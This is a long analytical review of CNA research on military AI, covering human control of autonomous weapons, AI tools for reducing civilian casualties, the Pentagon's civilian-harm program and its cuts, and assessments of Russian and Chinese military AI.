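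CNA reports that the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, apparently without harming its missions or its own safety. It thinks a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. In the earlier example, if better planning kept 25 of the 50 groups of civilians from coming under suspicion, people who still recognized four in five of the rest as civilians would mistakenly attack five groups instead of ten.

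This is plausible, but the report does not quantify the drop in casualties or separate the effect of planning from that of other changes. McChrystal also restricted some kinds of military action, so part of the drop may have come from using less force.

In a comparison of aircraft in Afghanistan, drones had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times that of aircraft with pilots on board, although people decided to fire in both cases. CNA attributes the difference to the drones' complicated chain of command and to information that did not reach the people who needed it. It cautions that the finding is specific to that period and setting.

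None of this justifies giving up the final human check. In Afghanistan, adding safeguards earlier in the process helped while people still decided when to fire. CNA goes further in saying that human judgment is essential but need not mean "a finger on a trigger". To support that, it would need to compare mistaken attacks with and without a final human decision in similar conditions. CNA recommends comparing the error rates of autonomous and other weapons, but someone would have to use the autonomous ones first. It suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to distinguish, such as under water or in air defense.

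### Which risks did CNA consider real?

Lewis (2018) warns in *AI and Autonomy in War* that people who worry about military AI may be guarding against the wrong dangers, using the oil company BP as an example. When Tony Hayward took over BP in 2007, one of the new safety rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

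Lewis discounted several common concerns. One was that AI would destroy humanity. Lewis thought this would require "general AI" that can reason about many kinds of problems as people do, which was decades away if it was possible at all. Another was that autonomous weapons are already illegal because they offend the "public conscience," a phrase from the law of war. Lewis replied that opinions about new technology change quickly and that polls are a poor basis for law. A third was that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians. Lewis thought this depended on the task. Software may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner but not an insurgent from a villager who carries a gun for protection, so militaries should certify it only for tasks it can do.

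Lewis was concerned about more ordinary risks. Operators may trust a system too much or use it for something it was not designed to do. Test methods developed for predictable software may miss the faults of a system that learns. Training data may be biased. If a weapon operates out of contact, there may be nobody to resolve conflicting information.

That list is still sound, but the distinction between narrow and general AI is out of date. Lewis described narrow AI as software for one specific task, which fits a vehicle detector but not a language model that can do thousands of tasks, or an agent that chooses how to reach a goal. Any reassurance that depends on military AI being narrow therefore needs a new argument.

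#### Nine ways to reduce the risk

The 2019 report turned these ideas into a plan for the Navy. It names three technical risks of AI in general: bias, behavior that nobody can predict or explain, and tampering. Lewis thought the Navy lacked the expertise to do basic research on these risks and should work with universities and companies. Under the plan, the Navy would also run regular experiments pairing people with machines, measure the results, and make someone responsible for managing the risks.

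For autonomous weapons, Lewis lists nine operational steps:

- arrange the surroundings to allow more time for decisions;
- plan missions that need less force;
- design systems that can warn or disable before they kill;
- keep track of who is in the area well before any decision to fire;
- choose a mode of autonomy that suits the situation;
- have informed people supervise;
- limit the weapon's effects and the places or targets it may attack;
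- let an uncrewed system take more risk than a crewed one would;
- prepare a safe routine in case an enemy jams communications.

An uncrewed patrol boat might guard a naval harbor against speedboats full of explosives. If a speedboat travels at 20 meters a second and the patrol boat first reacts when the speedboat is 600 meters away, that leaves 30 seconds to decide what to do. If the Navy marks a warning line 3 kilometers out, that leaves 150 seconds. The patrol boat can use the extra time to sound a warning and send pictures to an operator. It can also move closer for a better look, since it has no crew to protect. If it loses its radio link, it can lock its gun and return to the dock.

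Most of these steps would help with any weapon, including one that a person fires. They also cost less than building a better classifier, and the Navy can adopt them without understanding how its neural networks make decisions. Their main weakness is that Lewis does not estimate how much each step reduces the risk or how many steps a commander needs.

### Turning 565 concerns into requirements

Two Navy offices later asked CNA what to consider before letting a system make decisions. Stumborg and colleagues searched almost 200 documents, from military doctrine to the publications of groups that want to ban autonomous weapons, and collected 4,641 concerns. They removed duplicates and anything unrelated to autonomy or that no one could measure, test or act on. They sorted the remaining 565 into 13 groups, which they call the dimensions of autonomous decision-making.

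The dimensions cover shared terminology, legal accountability, the degree of autonomy, whether autonomy is necessary, command and control, protected people and objects, records of a system's development, records of its use, teamwork between people and machines, testing, training, the length and area of a mission, and civil and natural rights. Stumborg and colleagues do not choose between "human judgment" and "human control." They argue that neither would be enough even if everyone agreed on the definitions, because many of the 565 concerns have little to do with either.

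Each concern is a question that engineers can turn into a requirement. For example, "Can the system recognize a Red Cross or Red Crescent?" becomes "The system shall recognize a Red Cross or Red Crescent." Once that requirement is in a contract, the government can generally refuse to pay a company that doesn't meet it. A commander and the unit's lawyers can also use the questions as a checklist before a mission.

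Here is how six of the dimensions might apply to the patrol boat. The requirements are invented.

| Dimension | Question | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal accountability | Is someone accountable at every moment? | The boat shall not unlock its gun until a named officer has accepted responsibility for the watch. |
| Degree of autonomy | Can the commander adjust it? | The boat shall have a mode in which it can track and warn but cannot fire. |
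| Command and control | Does the system fail safely? | The boat shall lock its gun within five seconds of losing its radio link. |
| Protected people and objects | Can the system recognize protective symbols? | By day, the boat shall recognize at least 95 percent of marked vessels at 500 meters. |
| Records of use | Can investigators reconstruct what happened? | The boat shall save its sensor data and all operator commands for every warning and shot. |
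| Length and area of mission | Could conditions change during the mission? | The boat shall lock its gun if it leaves the harbor or if 12 hours pass without a new risk assessment. |

CNA's version of the requirement about symbols doesn't specify a success rate, distance or lighting conditions, so a company could claim to meet it after one successful demonstration. SEI's test scenarios would supply those details.

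Some of the questions have no engineering answer yet. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing "between benign and hostile intentions" would probably require extensive basic research. They did not rank the questions by importance, because importance depends on the mission. The ability to recognize a surrender came up in only two of their documents, but it may be vital.

A program manager sorts the checklist's relevant questions into requirements the system must meet and features that would be nice to have. The commander who receives the system inherits any risk that the manager leaves in place. The checklist is useful because it makes this risk visible, but it can't make up for a sensor the system lacks.

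### Who is responsible when control is spread out?

In the Patriot case, planners left out the return corridors, trainers neglected cross-checking, the software misread a track, and an operator didn't look at the data. If all of them shared control, it is hard to say who is to blame for the pilot's death, which is a serious objection to wider control. Requiring a person to approve each attack may not prevent every mistake, but it does identify someone who made the decision.

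The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow raised a related problem, the "responsibility gap." If a machine chooses to do something that would be a war crime for a soldier, there may be nobody a court could fairly punish. Lewis answered that this could happen only with general AI, which might act on a will of its own. If a less capable system made a mistaken attack, Lewis argued, investigators would treat it like an attack by a faulty missile. They would look at everyone from the operator to the top of the chain of command and hold the decision-maker responsible for a fault that he or she could have anticipated.

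That condition leaves much of the gap open. The faults of neural networks are often hard to anticipate, as in IDA's example of the car and the cliff road. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a fault, nobody is responsible for it by Lewis's test, even though the software has no will of its own. Lewis compares this to a bridge that collapses under conditions beyond its design limits, but engineers know a bridge's limits much better than anyone knows a large network's.

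Stumborg and colleagues have a better answer to the problem of shared control. For every moment of an operation and every component in use, they ask whether someone both understands the component and its risks and is legally accountable for authorizing its use. They also ask whether there are protections against a "moral buffer," in which users come to feel that the machine is responsible for harm.

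This would prevent responsibility from being diluted, provided that the named people understand their components. That may be difficult because the Pentagon wants to combine sensors and weapons from different units at short notice. Stumborg and colleagues note that commanders may not know which components they are using until the last moment. An officer who learns only seconds before an attack that a targeting program is involved can accept legal responsibility for it, but can hardly judge its risks.

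### Do these lessons hold at machine speed?

The errors CNA studied happened at human speed, and people often had time to notice them. At Nasiriyah, someone realized after about 20 minutes that the A-10s were attacking Marines. Ten autonomous weapons that each attacked once a minute could carry out 200 attacks in that time. If they all ran the same software, they might all make the same mistake, whereas ten pilots probably wouldn't.

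CNA's 2018 and 2019 reports do not answer this objection directly. Lewis comes closest when discussing testing, noting that communication breakdowns often do no harm because people correct them over time, but that an autonomous weapon may not be in contact long enough for that. This supports the critics. Lewis responds by proposing to build in protections beforehand and use data from several systems to catch errors.

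Speed weakens some safeguards more than others. A supervisor who can cancel an attack is of little use if the weapon fires within a second, but limits on where the weapon may operate and how often it may fire work at any speed. If each of the ten weapons could attack only twice before a person had to renew its permission, a shared fault could cause at most 20 mistaken attacks before someone had a chance to notice. Stumborg and colleagues include the similar idea of giving a platform less autonomy if it carries more ammunition.

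Sometimes a person would be too slow to help. Supersonic missiles that skim the sea leave a ship very little time to respond, and CNA notes that identifying them automatically makes them easier to defend against. In the open ocean, where few civilians are likely to be in the way, letting the ship's defenses fire by themselves may well be safer. This argument is much weaker for a patrol boat in a busy harbor, where the Navy can gain time by moving the warning line.

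### When a machine recommends and a person approves

A program that suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides whether to attack. Lewis pointed out in 2018 that such programs were already in use but were receiving less attention than autonomous weapons. Lewis's example was Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Lewis also wanted policies to keep AI out of "signature strikes," in which forces attack unidentified people because they behave like militants. An opaque program could make it even harder to tell why someone had become a target.

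Stumborg and colleagues write that if a machine does not act without human approval, the human has made the decision and the machine is only an aid. That may be correct in law, but in practice, whether the human makes the decision depends on what they do before approving. Stumborg and colleagues themselves ask whether the human role has shrunk to "(mindlessly) pressing a 'fire' button" at the system's prompt.

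Suppose a headquarters has four officers who each spend ten hours a day reviewing suggested targets. With 200 suggestions a day, they have 12 minutes for each. If new software produces 2,000, they have 72 seconds. But time alone is not enough. In Uruzgan, three and a half hours of watching did not prevent the attack on the people in the vehicles, because the troops who made the decision never received the one report that mentioned children. A rule that requires human approval would do more good if it also specified how much time reviewers must have and which independent sources they must check.

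## Can military AI reduce harm to civilians?

CNA's 2018 report on human control dealt with how to keep autonomous weapons from attacking the wrong people. CNA researchers later asked whether AI could also prevent some of the mistakes soldiers already make.

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to protect them. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, argue that governments have spent years debating whether using AI would violate the ban on attacking civilians and have neglected how it could help forces take precautions. In June 2021, six governments, including the United States, made a similar point at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A cheap warning system that worked might even change what the law requires, since a precaution arguably becomes feasible once a force has the means to take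 it.

### How CNA worked out what goes wrong

CNA's method came from its research on friendly fire after the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its analysts reconstructed incidents from investigation reports, data recorded by combat systems, and news stories. In one case that also harmed civilians, a pilot had matched correct information about an enemy to the wrong place. CNA later used the same method to study civilian casualties. It has analyzed about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, including attacks by the Saudi-led coalition.

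Lewis and Ilachinski break the two main causes, misidentification and collateral damage, into specific patterns. Soldiers may misread how a civilian looks or behaves, or they may lose track of a real enemy and mistake a civilian for that person. In most of CNA's collateral damage cases, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. They did not notice a family inside a building, a civilian walked into the area, or the weapon set off a second explosion.

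The data sometimes contradicted common sense. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but casualties then rose because soldiers had lost one of their only ways to warn drivers. Changes based on CNA's analysis cut civilian harm by 20 percent within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. These changes, which included new rules for air strikes and checkpoints, didn't involve AI.

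They suggest starting with four uses of AI:

| What goes wrong | What the software would do |
|---|---|
| Someone enters the target area just before an attack | Watch the surroundings and warn the operator |
| The scene has changed since planners estimated the risk to civilians | Compare old and new images and point out differences, such as extra cars by a building |
| A drone loses its target and follows a civilian instead | Warn that the person or vehicle no longer matches |
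| Nobody notices a red cross or red crescent | Recognize the symbol and alert the chain of command |

CNA's 2023 paper *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* lists 12 pathways to civilian harm and says that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. The evidence for such a broad claim is thin. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski compared 26 civilian protection tasks with 33 kinds of AI and marked roughly 190 of the 858 pairs as promising. They relied on their own judgment, so the exercise shows where AI might be relevant but not whether it would work.

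### Spotting people who enter the target area

Drone operators often zoom in on a target just before they fire, so they may not see a person or car approaching from the side until it is too late to steer the weapon away. Some crews in Afghanistan switched to a wider view before deciding to fire. Lewis and Ilachinski want software like Project Maven's to keep watching that wider area. They don't give a detailed design, but it might work like this:

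1. The crew marks the target, and the software calculates the area in which the weapon could hurt people.
2. A second camera keeps a wide view while the first zooms in.
3. The software finds people and vehicles and estimates whether any could reach the danger area before the weapon does.
4. If so, it warns the crew, who can wait or, after firing, steer the weapon somewhere safer.

Suppose the weapon is dangerous within 50 meters and takes 30 seconds to arrive. A person walking at 1.5 meters a second covers 45 meters in that time, so the software has to find pedestrians up to 95 meters from the target. A car at 10 meters a second covers 300 meters, so it has to find cars up to 350 meters away in every direction. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers that 700-meter width, a car is about 12 pixels long, but a person seen from above is only one or two pixels across, so the software would also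 need a closer view.

Developers would have to train the software on labeled aerial video of vehicles and people, including many children, filmed by day and at night. They would also need video of strikes that harmed no civilians. CNA's incidents all involve attacks that did, so they can't be used to estimate how often the software would raise a false alarm.

False alarms could be common. If civilians enter the area in 20 of 1,000 strikes, software that catches 90 percent of those cases and gives a false warning in 10 percent of the others would issue 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Fewer than one warning in six would be correct. That may be acceptable when the crew has time to wait a minute, but a crew supporting troops under fire might soon start ignoring the warnings. On a busy street, the software might warn constantly. It also couldn't detect a family indoors, because the camera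 wouldn't show them.

### Noticing that the drone is following the wrong car

CNA calls the second kind of mistake misassociation. For example, a drone team correctly identifies an enemy's car but loses sight of it in heavy traffic or under a bridge. When the view clears, the team starts following a similar car driven by a civilian, and nobody checks whether it is the same one.

Software could save pictures of the car from several angles when the team first identifies it. After every break in the view, it would compare those pictures with the car the team is now following and with other cars that could have come out from under the bridge. If the match was poor, it would prompt the team to identify the target again. To build this, developers would need many videos of cars disappearing from view and reappearing, with trackers on the cars to record which was which.

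The main danger is that a team may treat the lack of an alert as confirmation that it is following the right car. For example, a team's view might be interrupted 1,000 times, and after 50 of those interruptions the team might follow the wrong car. If the software catches 40 of those errors and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct cars, it gives no alert 865 times. The team has the wrong car in ten of those cases, or about one in 87, compared with one in 20 without the software. But if most cars in the area are the same model and color, the software might catch only 15 errors. The team would then have the wrong car in about one in 25 cases without an alert, which is hardly an improvement, though the team might feel much more certain.

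This software also can't help if the first identification was wrong, because it would faithfully keep the team on the same innocent driver.

### Would AI have prevented the Kabul strike?

Lewis and Ilachinski test their ideas on a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on August 29, 2021. The military thought it had hit a suicide bomber's car, but the driver was an aid worker, and a family was in the courtyard where the missile struck.

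A warning about people entering the area might have made the crew pause, which could have saved the family, but it would not have shown that the driver was innocent. To help crews recognize civilians, Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that models normal civilian life. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organization's office that day. Analysts routinely check whether a suspect visits places linked to the enemy, but they had no similar process for places that suggest someone is a civilian.

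The observation is useful, but it is a weak test of the tools because Lewis and Ilachinski already knew which facts mattered. Analysts at the time would have seen many stops, and a real bomber might also visit an aid office.

The software would also need the office's location. CNA's 2023 paper describes a system that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, was developing to share such locations. Aid groups would enter the locations of hospitals, offices and other civilian sites in a standard format, and armed forces could load them directly into their own systems. The records would sit on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterward, which would help investigators prove what a military had been told. But most of the problems CNA lists are late reports, duplicates and incompatible formats, which an ordinary database with a common format could fix just as well. A blockchain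 can also preserve errors in the addresses entered. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, so the system's future is unclear.

### Has anyone built these tools?

Australia's armed forces have run field experiments on recognizing protective symbols. Lewis and Ilachinski say in a footnote that the experiments showed the idea was useful, but give no results.

The best evidence from the United States comes from the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation* lists as a client. In fiscal 2024, the center had two contracted analysts studying new technology, including AI, according to its *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025). The center also joined a working group on gaps in the military's methods for estimating collateral damage. One gap concerned people who enter the target area.

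The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes two working tools that the center produced in fiscal 2025. One adds a layer of information about civilians to the maps that commanders use in the Maven Smart System. The other is a prototype AI assistant that gives staff quick access to the center's knowledge. In an Army exercise, a pilot version cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent.

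The Department of War doesn't say how accurate the faster work was. A defense official told The Intercept that the map layer gave civilians a "better layer of protection" (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). But there is no public evidence that either tool, or any of CNA's four proposed uses, has reduced civilian harm.

If 2 percent of strikes harm civilians and a tool halves that, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes with the tool and 2,300 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The US military carries out enough strikes for that. It used 13,629 munitions in its 2026 campaign against Iran. But researchers can't measure a fall in civilian harm if the military doesn't record it, and in May the commander knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties.

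### Safer strikes, but more of them

The most serious objection to CNA's proposal is that the same tools can speed up targeting. For example, software that helps a drone follow the right car also makes that car easier to attack. CNA designed its map layer to support targeting and fires (the use of artillery, missiles and similar weapons) as well as civilian protection. Three Army corps asked for better versions of the assistant, partly to improve targeting.

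If AI cuts the share of strikes that harm civilians from 2 percent to 1 percent, 1,000 strikes will cause 10 such incidents instead of 20. But if AI also lets the force carry out 3,000 strikes, there will be 30. The rate alone would not show this increase, so any assessment of AI should track both the rate and the number of incidents, as CNA's work in Afghanistan did.

CNA gives a partial reply in its 2023 paper, calling it a "common myth" that armed forces must use less force to protect civilians. It says that US operations have become both more effective and less harmful when the military made civilian protection part of all its planning and kept learning from its mistakes. US commanders seem to agree. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said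 in a memo that the protection program had improved the command's accuracy, "making us more lethal."

This shows that the two goals can be compatible, but it doesn't answer the objection about the number of strikes. Greater accuracy might let a force achieve its aims with fewer strikes, or encourage commanders to approve targets they would once have left alone. Lewis and Ilachinski did not expect technology to settle this. They called the remaining problem "a matter of will" and saw no military acquiring equipment mainly to protect civilians.

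### The end of the Pentagon's plan

For a few years the Pentagon tried to meet CNA's two conditions. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by September 2025. ProPublica traces the plan to work that began under the first Trump administration. CNA says its recommendations informed the plan, which is plausible because the first of the nine earlier studies that shaped it was by Lewis. The Joint Staff published that study in April 2013.

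The center opened in April 2023 with five staff and had about 40 by January 2025. In February, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the program. In March, officials told employees that the center and a related policy office would close, as Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked commanders to choose among a 65 percent cut, a small office in Washington, and abolishing the program. Nine commanders chose the cut, and two asked to keep the whole program.

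Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the center, which remained open with nine people. Across the military, the program shrank from nearly 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people for this work, but it had one when the war with Iran began. Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, told The Intercept that the center now has "little to no influence" on operations.

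The plan had problems besides the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025, but had fully completed none by the deadline. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each action. After the February proposals, offices stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to begin operating in October 2025. The database could have supplied much of the data for testing CNA's ideas. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires, but the under secretary for policy rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan to comply.

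The research centers still did some work for the office in fiscal 2025. CNA helped run a classified wargame about protecting civilians in a large Pacific war. IDA studied how to assess harm when there are too many strikes to investigate one by one, and recommended using AI to analyze the data.

On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early accounts of the unreleased investigation, outdated intelligence was to blame. Comparing old and new images, as CNA proposed, might catch that kind of mistake if someone takes a new image and acts on the warning. Democratic senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed to the strike.

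In April 2026 the under secretary for policy proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders supported this, according to Defense One, but in August it was still a proposal. The next month, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. The United States co-founded the group but sent no delegation, as Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

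## What has CNA found about Russian and Chinese military AI?

CNA's researchers found that military writers in Russia and China expect AI to be essential in future wars, but disagree about how much control to give it and doubt that it is reliable enough for some tasks. Some Americans worry that rivals will not take the time to test and supervise AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that its military might not follow the "same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the American one. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a CNA study of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), quotes this warning at the start. CNA has studied Russia in a similar way.

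The JAIC commissioned the main study of Russia, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), which grew out of more than 20 issues of a biweekly newsletter. The official form for one issue, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia Issue 5* (Fink, 2020), also lists the JAIC as a sponsor. CNA published a similar newsletter on China, *The China AI and Autonomy Report*. CNA doesn't name a sponsor for that newsletter or for the 2021 China study, so the JAIC's role in the work on China is less certain.

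### Reading what armies publish

Edmonds and colleagues read Russian laws, official statements, military journals, conference papers and companies' product descriptions in the original language. For the military chapters, they relied more on Russian news reports. They warned that many people who speak and write about AI don't necessarily understand it, and asked CNA's AI specialists to help judge technical claims.

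For China, Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for two phrases, "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization," in articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. They started from the day Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up its use of AI. They found 52 articles and sorted them by theme. About 69 percent came from *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, and researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter.

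This method is useful for learning what officers are arguing about, but much less so for learning what their weapons can do. For example, the POM-3, a Russian landmine, has a sensor that detects ground vibrations, and the head of the institute that developed it said the mine could tell a soldier's footsteps from a farmer's. Edmonds and colleagues reported the claim but said it was unclear what the AI consisted of or what assumptions it would have to rely on.

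They had no error rate to report either, and even a low one could mislead, as with IDA's imaginary route checker. If the mine correctly identified 95 percent of soldiers and 95 percent of civilians, but 50 civilians walked past for every soldier, civilians would trigger nearly three in four explosions.

Edmonds and colleagues deliberately "cast a wide net" in CNA's list of Russian systems because they wanted to map the whole field, even though many news reports said only that a weapon had "AI components." The list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but counting its entries would greatly overstate what Russia had in service.

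Some of the Chinese articles were also wrong about other countries. One author, citing unnamed media reports, wrote that American forces had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007. Several Russian officers misjudged an American debate when they cited as evidence of US thinking an American article that called for an automated nuclear "dead hand". They did not mention that Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, had publicly rejected the idea. CNA's analysts could easily make the same kind of mistake by treating a colonel's article in a Russian journal as evidence of Russian thinking.

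### Russia's institutions, money and machines

The Russian effort that CNA described in 2021 depended heavily on the state. The Ministry of Defense set the direction, and Rostec, a state-owned conglomerate, built much of the equipment. The Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon research agency DARPA, paid for experimental machines. Direct cooperation between civilian and military researchers was fairly rare, and it was unclear whether private companies wanted to take part.

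Russia's AI effort was short of money. In 2019 Sber, a bank that was turning itself into a technology company, drafted a national plan that put the cost of developing AI through 2024 at 392 billion rubles. In December 2020 a deputy prime minister told President Putin that the government's AI project would get 86.5 billion, including 55 billion from Sber. The project's priorities were civilian, such as health care and farming, so these figures are a poor guide to military spending, but the army expected to benefit from civilian advances. One Russian institute estimated that China was investing 350 times as much in AI as Russia.

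CNA also found that Russia lacked computing power and depended on chips from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Skilled programmers were leaving for better-paid jobs abroad. Companies that relied on government grants had little reason to take risks.

The systems on CNA's list varied widely in how close they were to use:

| System | What it is | What Russian sources claimed | Status in 2021 |
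|---|---|---|---|
| Okhotnik | Stealthy combat drone | It can fly with a piloted fighter, whose pilot commands it | First joint flight in 2019, fielding due to start in 2024 |
| Marker | Ground robot | It will carry out tasks far from its operator and share information with other Markers | Test bed for new technology |
| Bylina | Electronic warfare system carried on five trucks | It can identify enemy transmitters and jam them without an operator | Passed formal tests in 2017, fielding began in 2018 |
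| Poseidon | Nuclear-armed underwater drone | It can navigate by itself | In development, with no clear evidence of machine learning |

The defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, also described a program that would predict wars. Staff would enter the numbers of ships, aircraft and missiles that had gathered before earlier conflicts, such as the one in Yugoslavia, and the program would act as an "alarm clock" when it detected a similar pattern elsewhere. CNA found almost nothing about how it worked. The program would have few examples to learn from because such wars are rare, and the same ships might gather for an exercise.

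### What Russian officers wrote about human control

Russian leaders contradicted one another about human control of AI. Putin said in 2020 that AI would never replace people and that AI systems should be their "faithful assistants." A month later Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who headed the General Staff's military academy, wrote that robots would inevitably shift from human control toward greater autonomy. Edmonds and colleagues could not find anyone who explained where human control should end and independent action begin. Russia's military encyclopedia didn't clarify this, since its definition of a robotic system doesn't distinguish between armed and unarmed machines, as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does.

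Russian writers agreed more about nuclear weapons. They wanted AI to help detect an attack and analyze a crisis, but generally wanted people to decide whether to launch. Even Perimeter, the Soviet-built system that Russia is thought to keep for retaliating if its leaders are dead, is probably only semi-automatic. Officials switch it on in a crisis, its sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack, and a human crew is believed to check the situation before any launch.

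At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia opposed new legal limits. Its diplomats argued that such weapons did not exist yet, that nobody had defined them properly, and that existing law was sufficient. The United States also opposed binding rules, but CNA judged that only Russia was unwilling even to work on definitions. Russia skipped the September 2020 meeting.

### How the forecasts fared in Ukraine

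Edmonds and colleagues judged in May 2021 that Russia was "not positioned to produce AI-related breakthroughs," but they warned against dismissing it. Russia had done little of the basic research behind the internet but had become a leader in using the internet as a weapon, and they thought it could do the same with AI by following closely behind others.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a look back published that September, found no public evidence that Russia was using AI in the war, though it noted that AI is hard to see from outside. Russian reconnaissance drones helped direct artillery with some success, but Ukraine destroyed many of them. Russia was short of long-range combat drones and seemed to be turning to Iran. It had no ground robots in combat, although in April 2021 the army had reported progress on its first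 unit of armed robots.

Many of the important drones were cheap commercial models, such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, which volunteers bought for the troops. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both used them to find targets and drop small bombs. CNA predicted that this experience would have a lasting effect on how Russia used drones and trained their crews.

Sanctions had also undone much of the foreign cooperation described in the first report. In 2021 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was planning a Russian AI network of 20 universities and more than 100,000 developers. A year later it had partly withdrawn from Russia for fear of sanctions. More programmers were also leaving the country. CNA called the outlook for Russian AI and autonomy "bleak."

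That forecast now looks too pessimistic about the army, though not about Russian research. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how the Russian military makes up for weak domestic language technology by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the United States, China and Europe and running them in closed military systems. In April 2026 Kateryna Bondar, also of CSIS, described how Russia tries whatever AI tools are available in combat and spreads those that work across its forces, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

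CNA's 2021 judgment has held up better than its 2022 one. The 2022 look back focused on lost researchers, lost partners and scarce chips. Those problems would cripple a country that had to build its own leading models, but they matter less to an army that can download a good model and needs only enough hardware to run it, so national rankings and research budgets were a poor guide to what Russia could put on a drone. CSIS's evidence covers what Russia has adopted, but doesn't show how much AI has improved its results on the battlefield.

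### What Chinese officers expected from AI

The PLA divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanized forces rely on the range and power of their weapons, "informatized" forces connect those weapons through networks, and "intelligentized" forces would use AI in everything from command to logistics. But few of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan read defined intelligent warfare, and they disagreed about what it would look like. Some expected swarms of thousands of cheap drones to exhaust an enemy's defenses, while others thought AI would let much smaller units do the same work.

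Most wanted people to remain in command, especially of strategy. One wrote that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race." Others would have people choose the mission and targets, and have machines carry out the reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment. A minority thought war would become too fast for human commanders. One pointed to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a sign that machines would eventually make strategic decisions.

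The support for human control may not reflect the writers' own views. Several cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war, which is safe to write in an official newspaper.

Their doubts about reliability are more convincing because they expressed them after Xi had ordered the PLA to move faster. They warned that AI could handle only a narrow range of problems and responded badly to new situations. Corrupted or unnecessary data could mislead it, and its conclusions were hard to interpret. Some feared it would fail to tell civilians from soldiers, or that nobody would know whom to hold responsible. Two researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences called for better ways to test and verify military data.

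An officer who lists AI's weaknesses may be thinking about how to attack American systems as well as how to fix Chinese ones. One author wrote that human ingenuity would be needed to degrade and destroy an enemy's intelligent weapons. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA would probably put a lot of effort into corrupting its opponents' data and disrupting their computers.

They also found arguments that could make a crisis more dangerous. Some authors thought faster decisions would favor whoever struck first, and that cheap robots would make war more likely by reducing deaths and spending. Others thought AI-enabled weapons would be destructive enough to deter war.

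CNA expected the PLA to adopt AI while these debates continued. That seems right but is hard to check. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. PLA researchers see AI-assisted battlefield command as the next step, though a distant one. Simulated battles would train officers who have never fought a war and produce data for a future "command brain." A program trained on those battles would also learn the simulation's errors, and the PLA has no recent war of its own to check the simulation against.

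### Chinese companies and language models

CNA's 2021 study dealt with ideas about future war, so it is little help in judging what the PLA gets from Chinese companies. Procurement notices are better evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for technology related to command, intelligence and targeting. These requests show what PLA offices intended to buy, but not whether anyone delivered a working product. The PLA can also keep its most sensitive purchases out of public notices.

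China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the armed forces and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian organizations. Notices mentioning the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became more frequent during 2025, according to a Jamestown Foundation report cited by Taipei Times (2025). The US State Department said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations.

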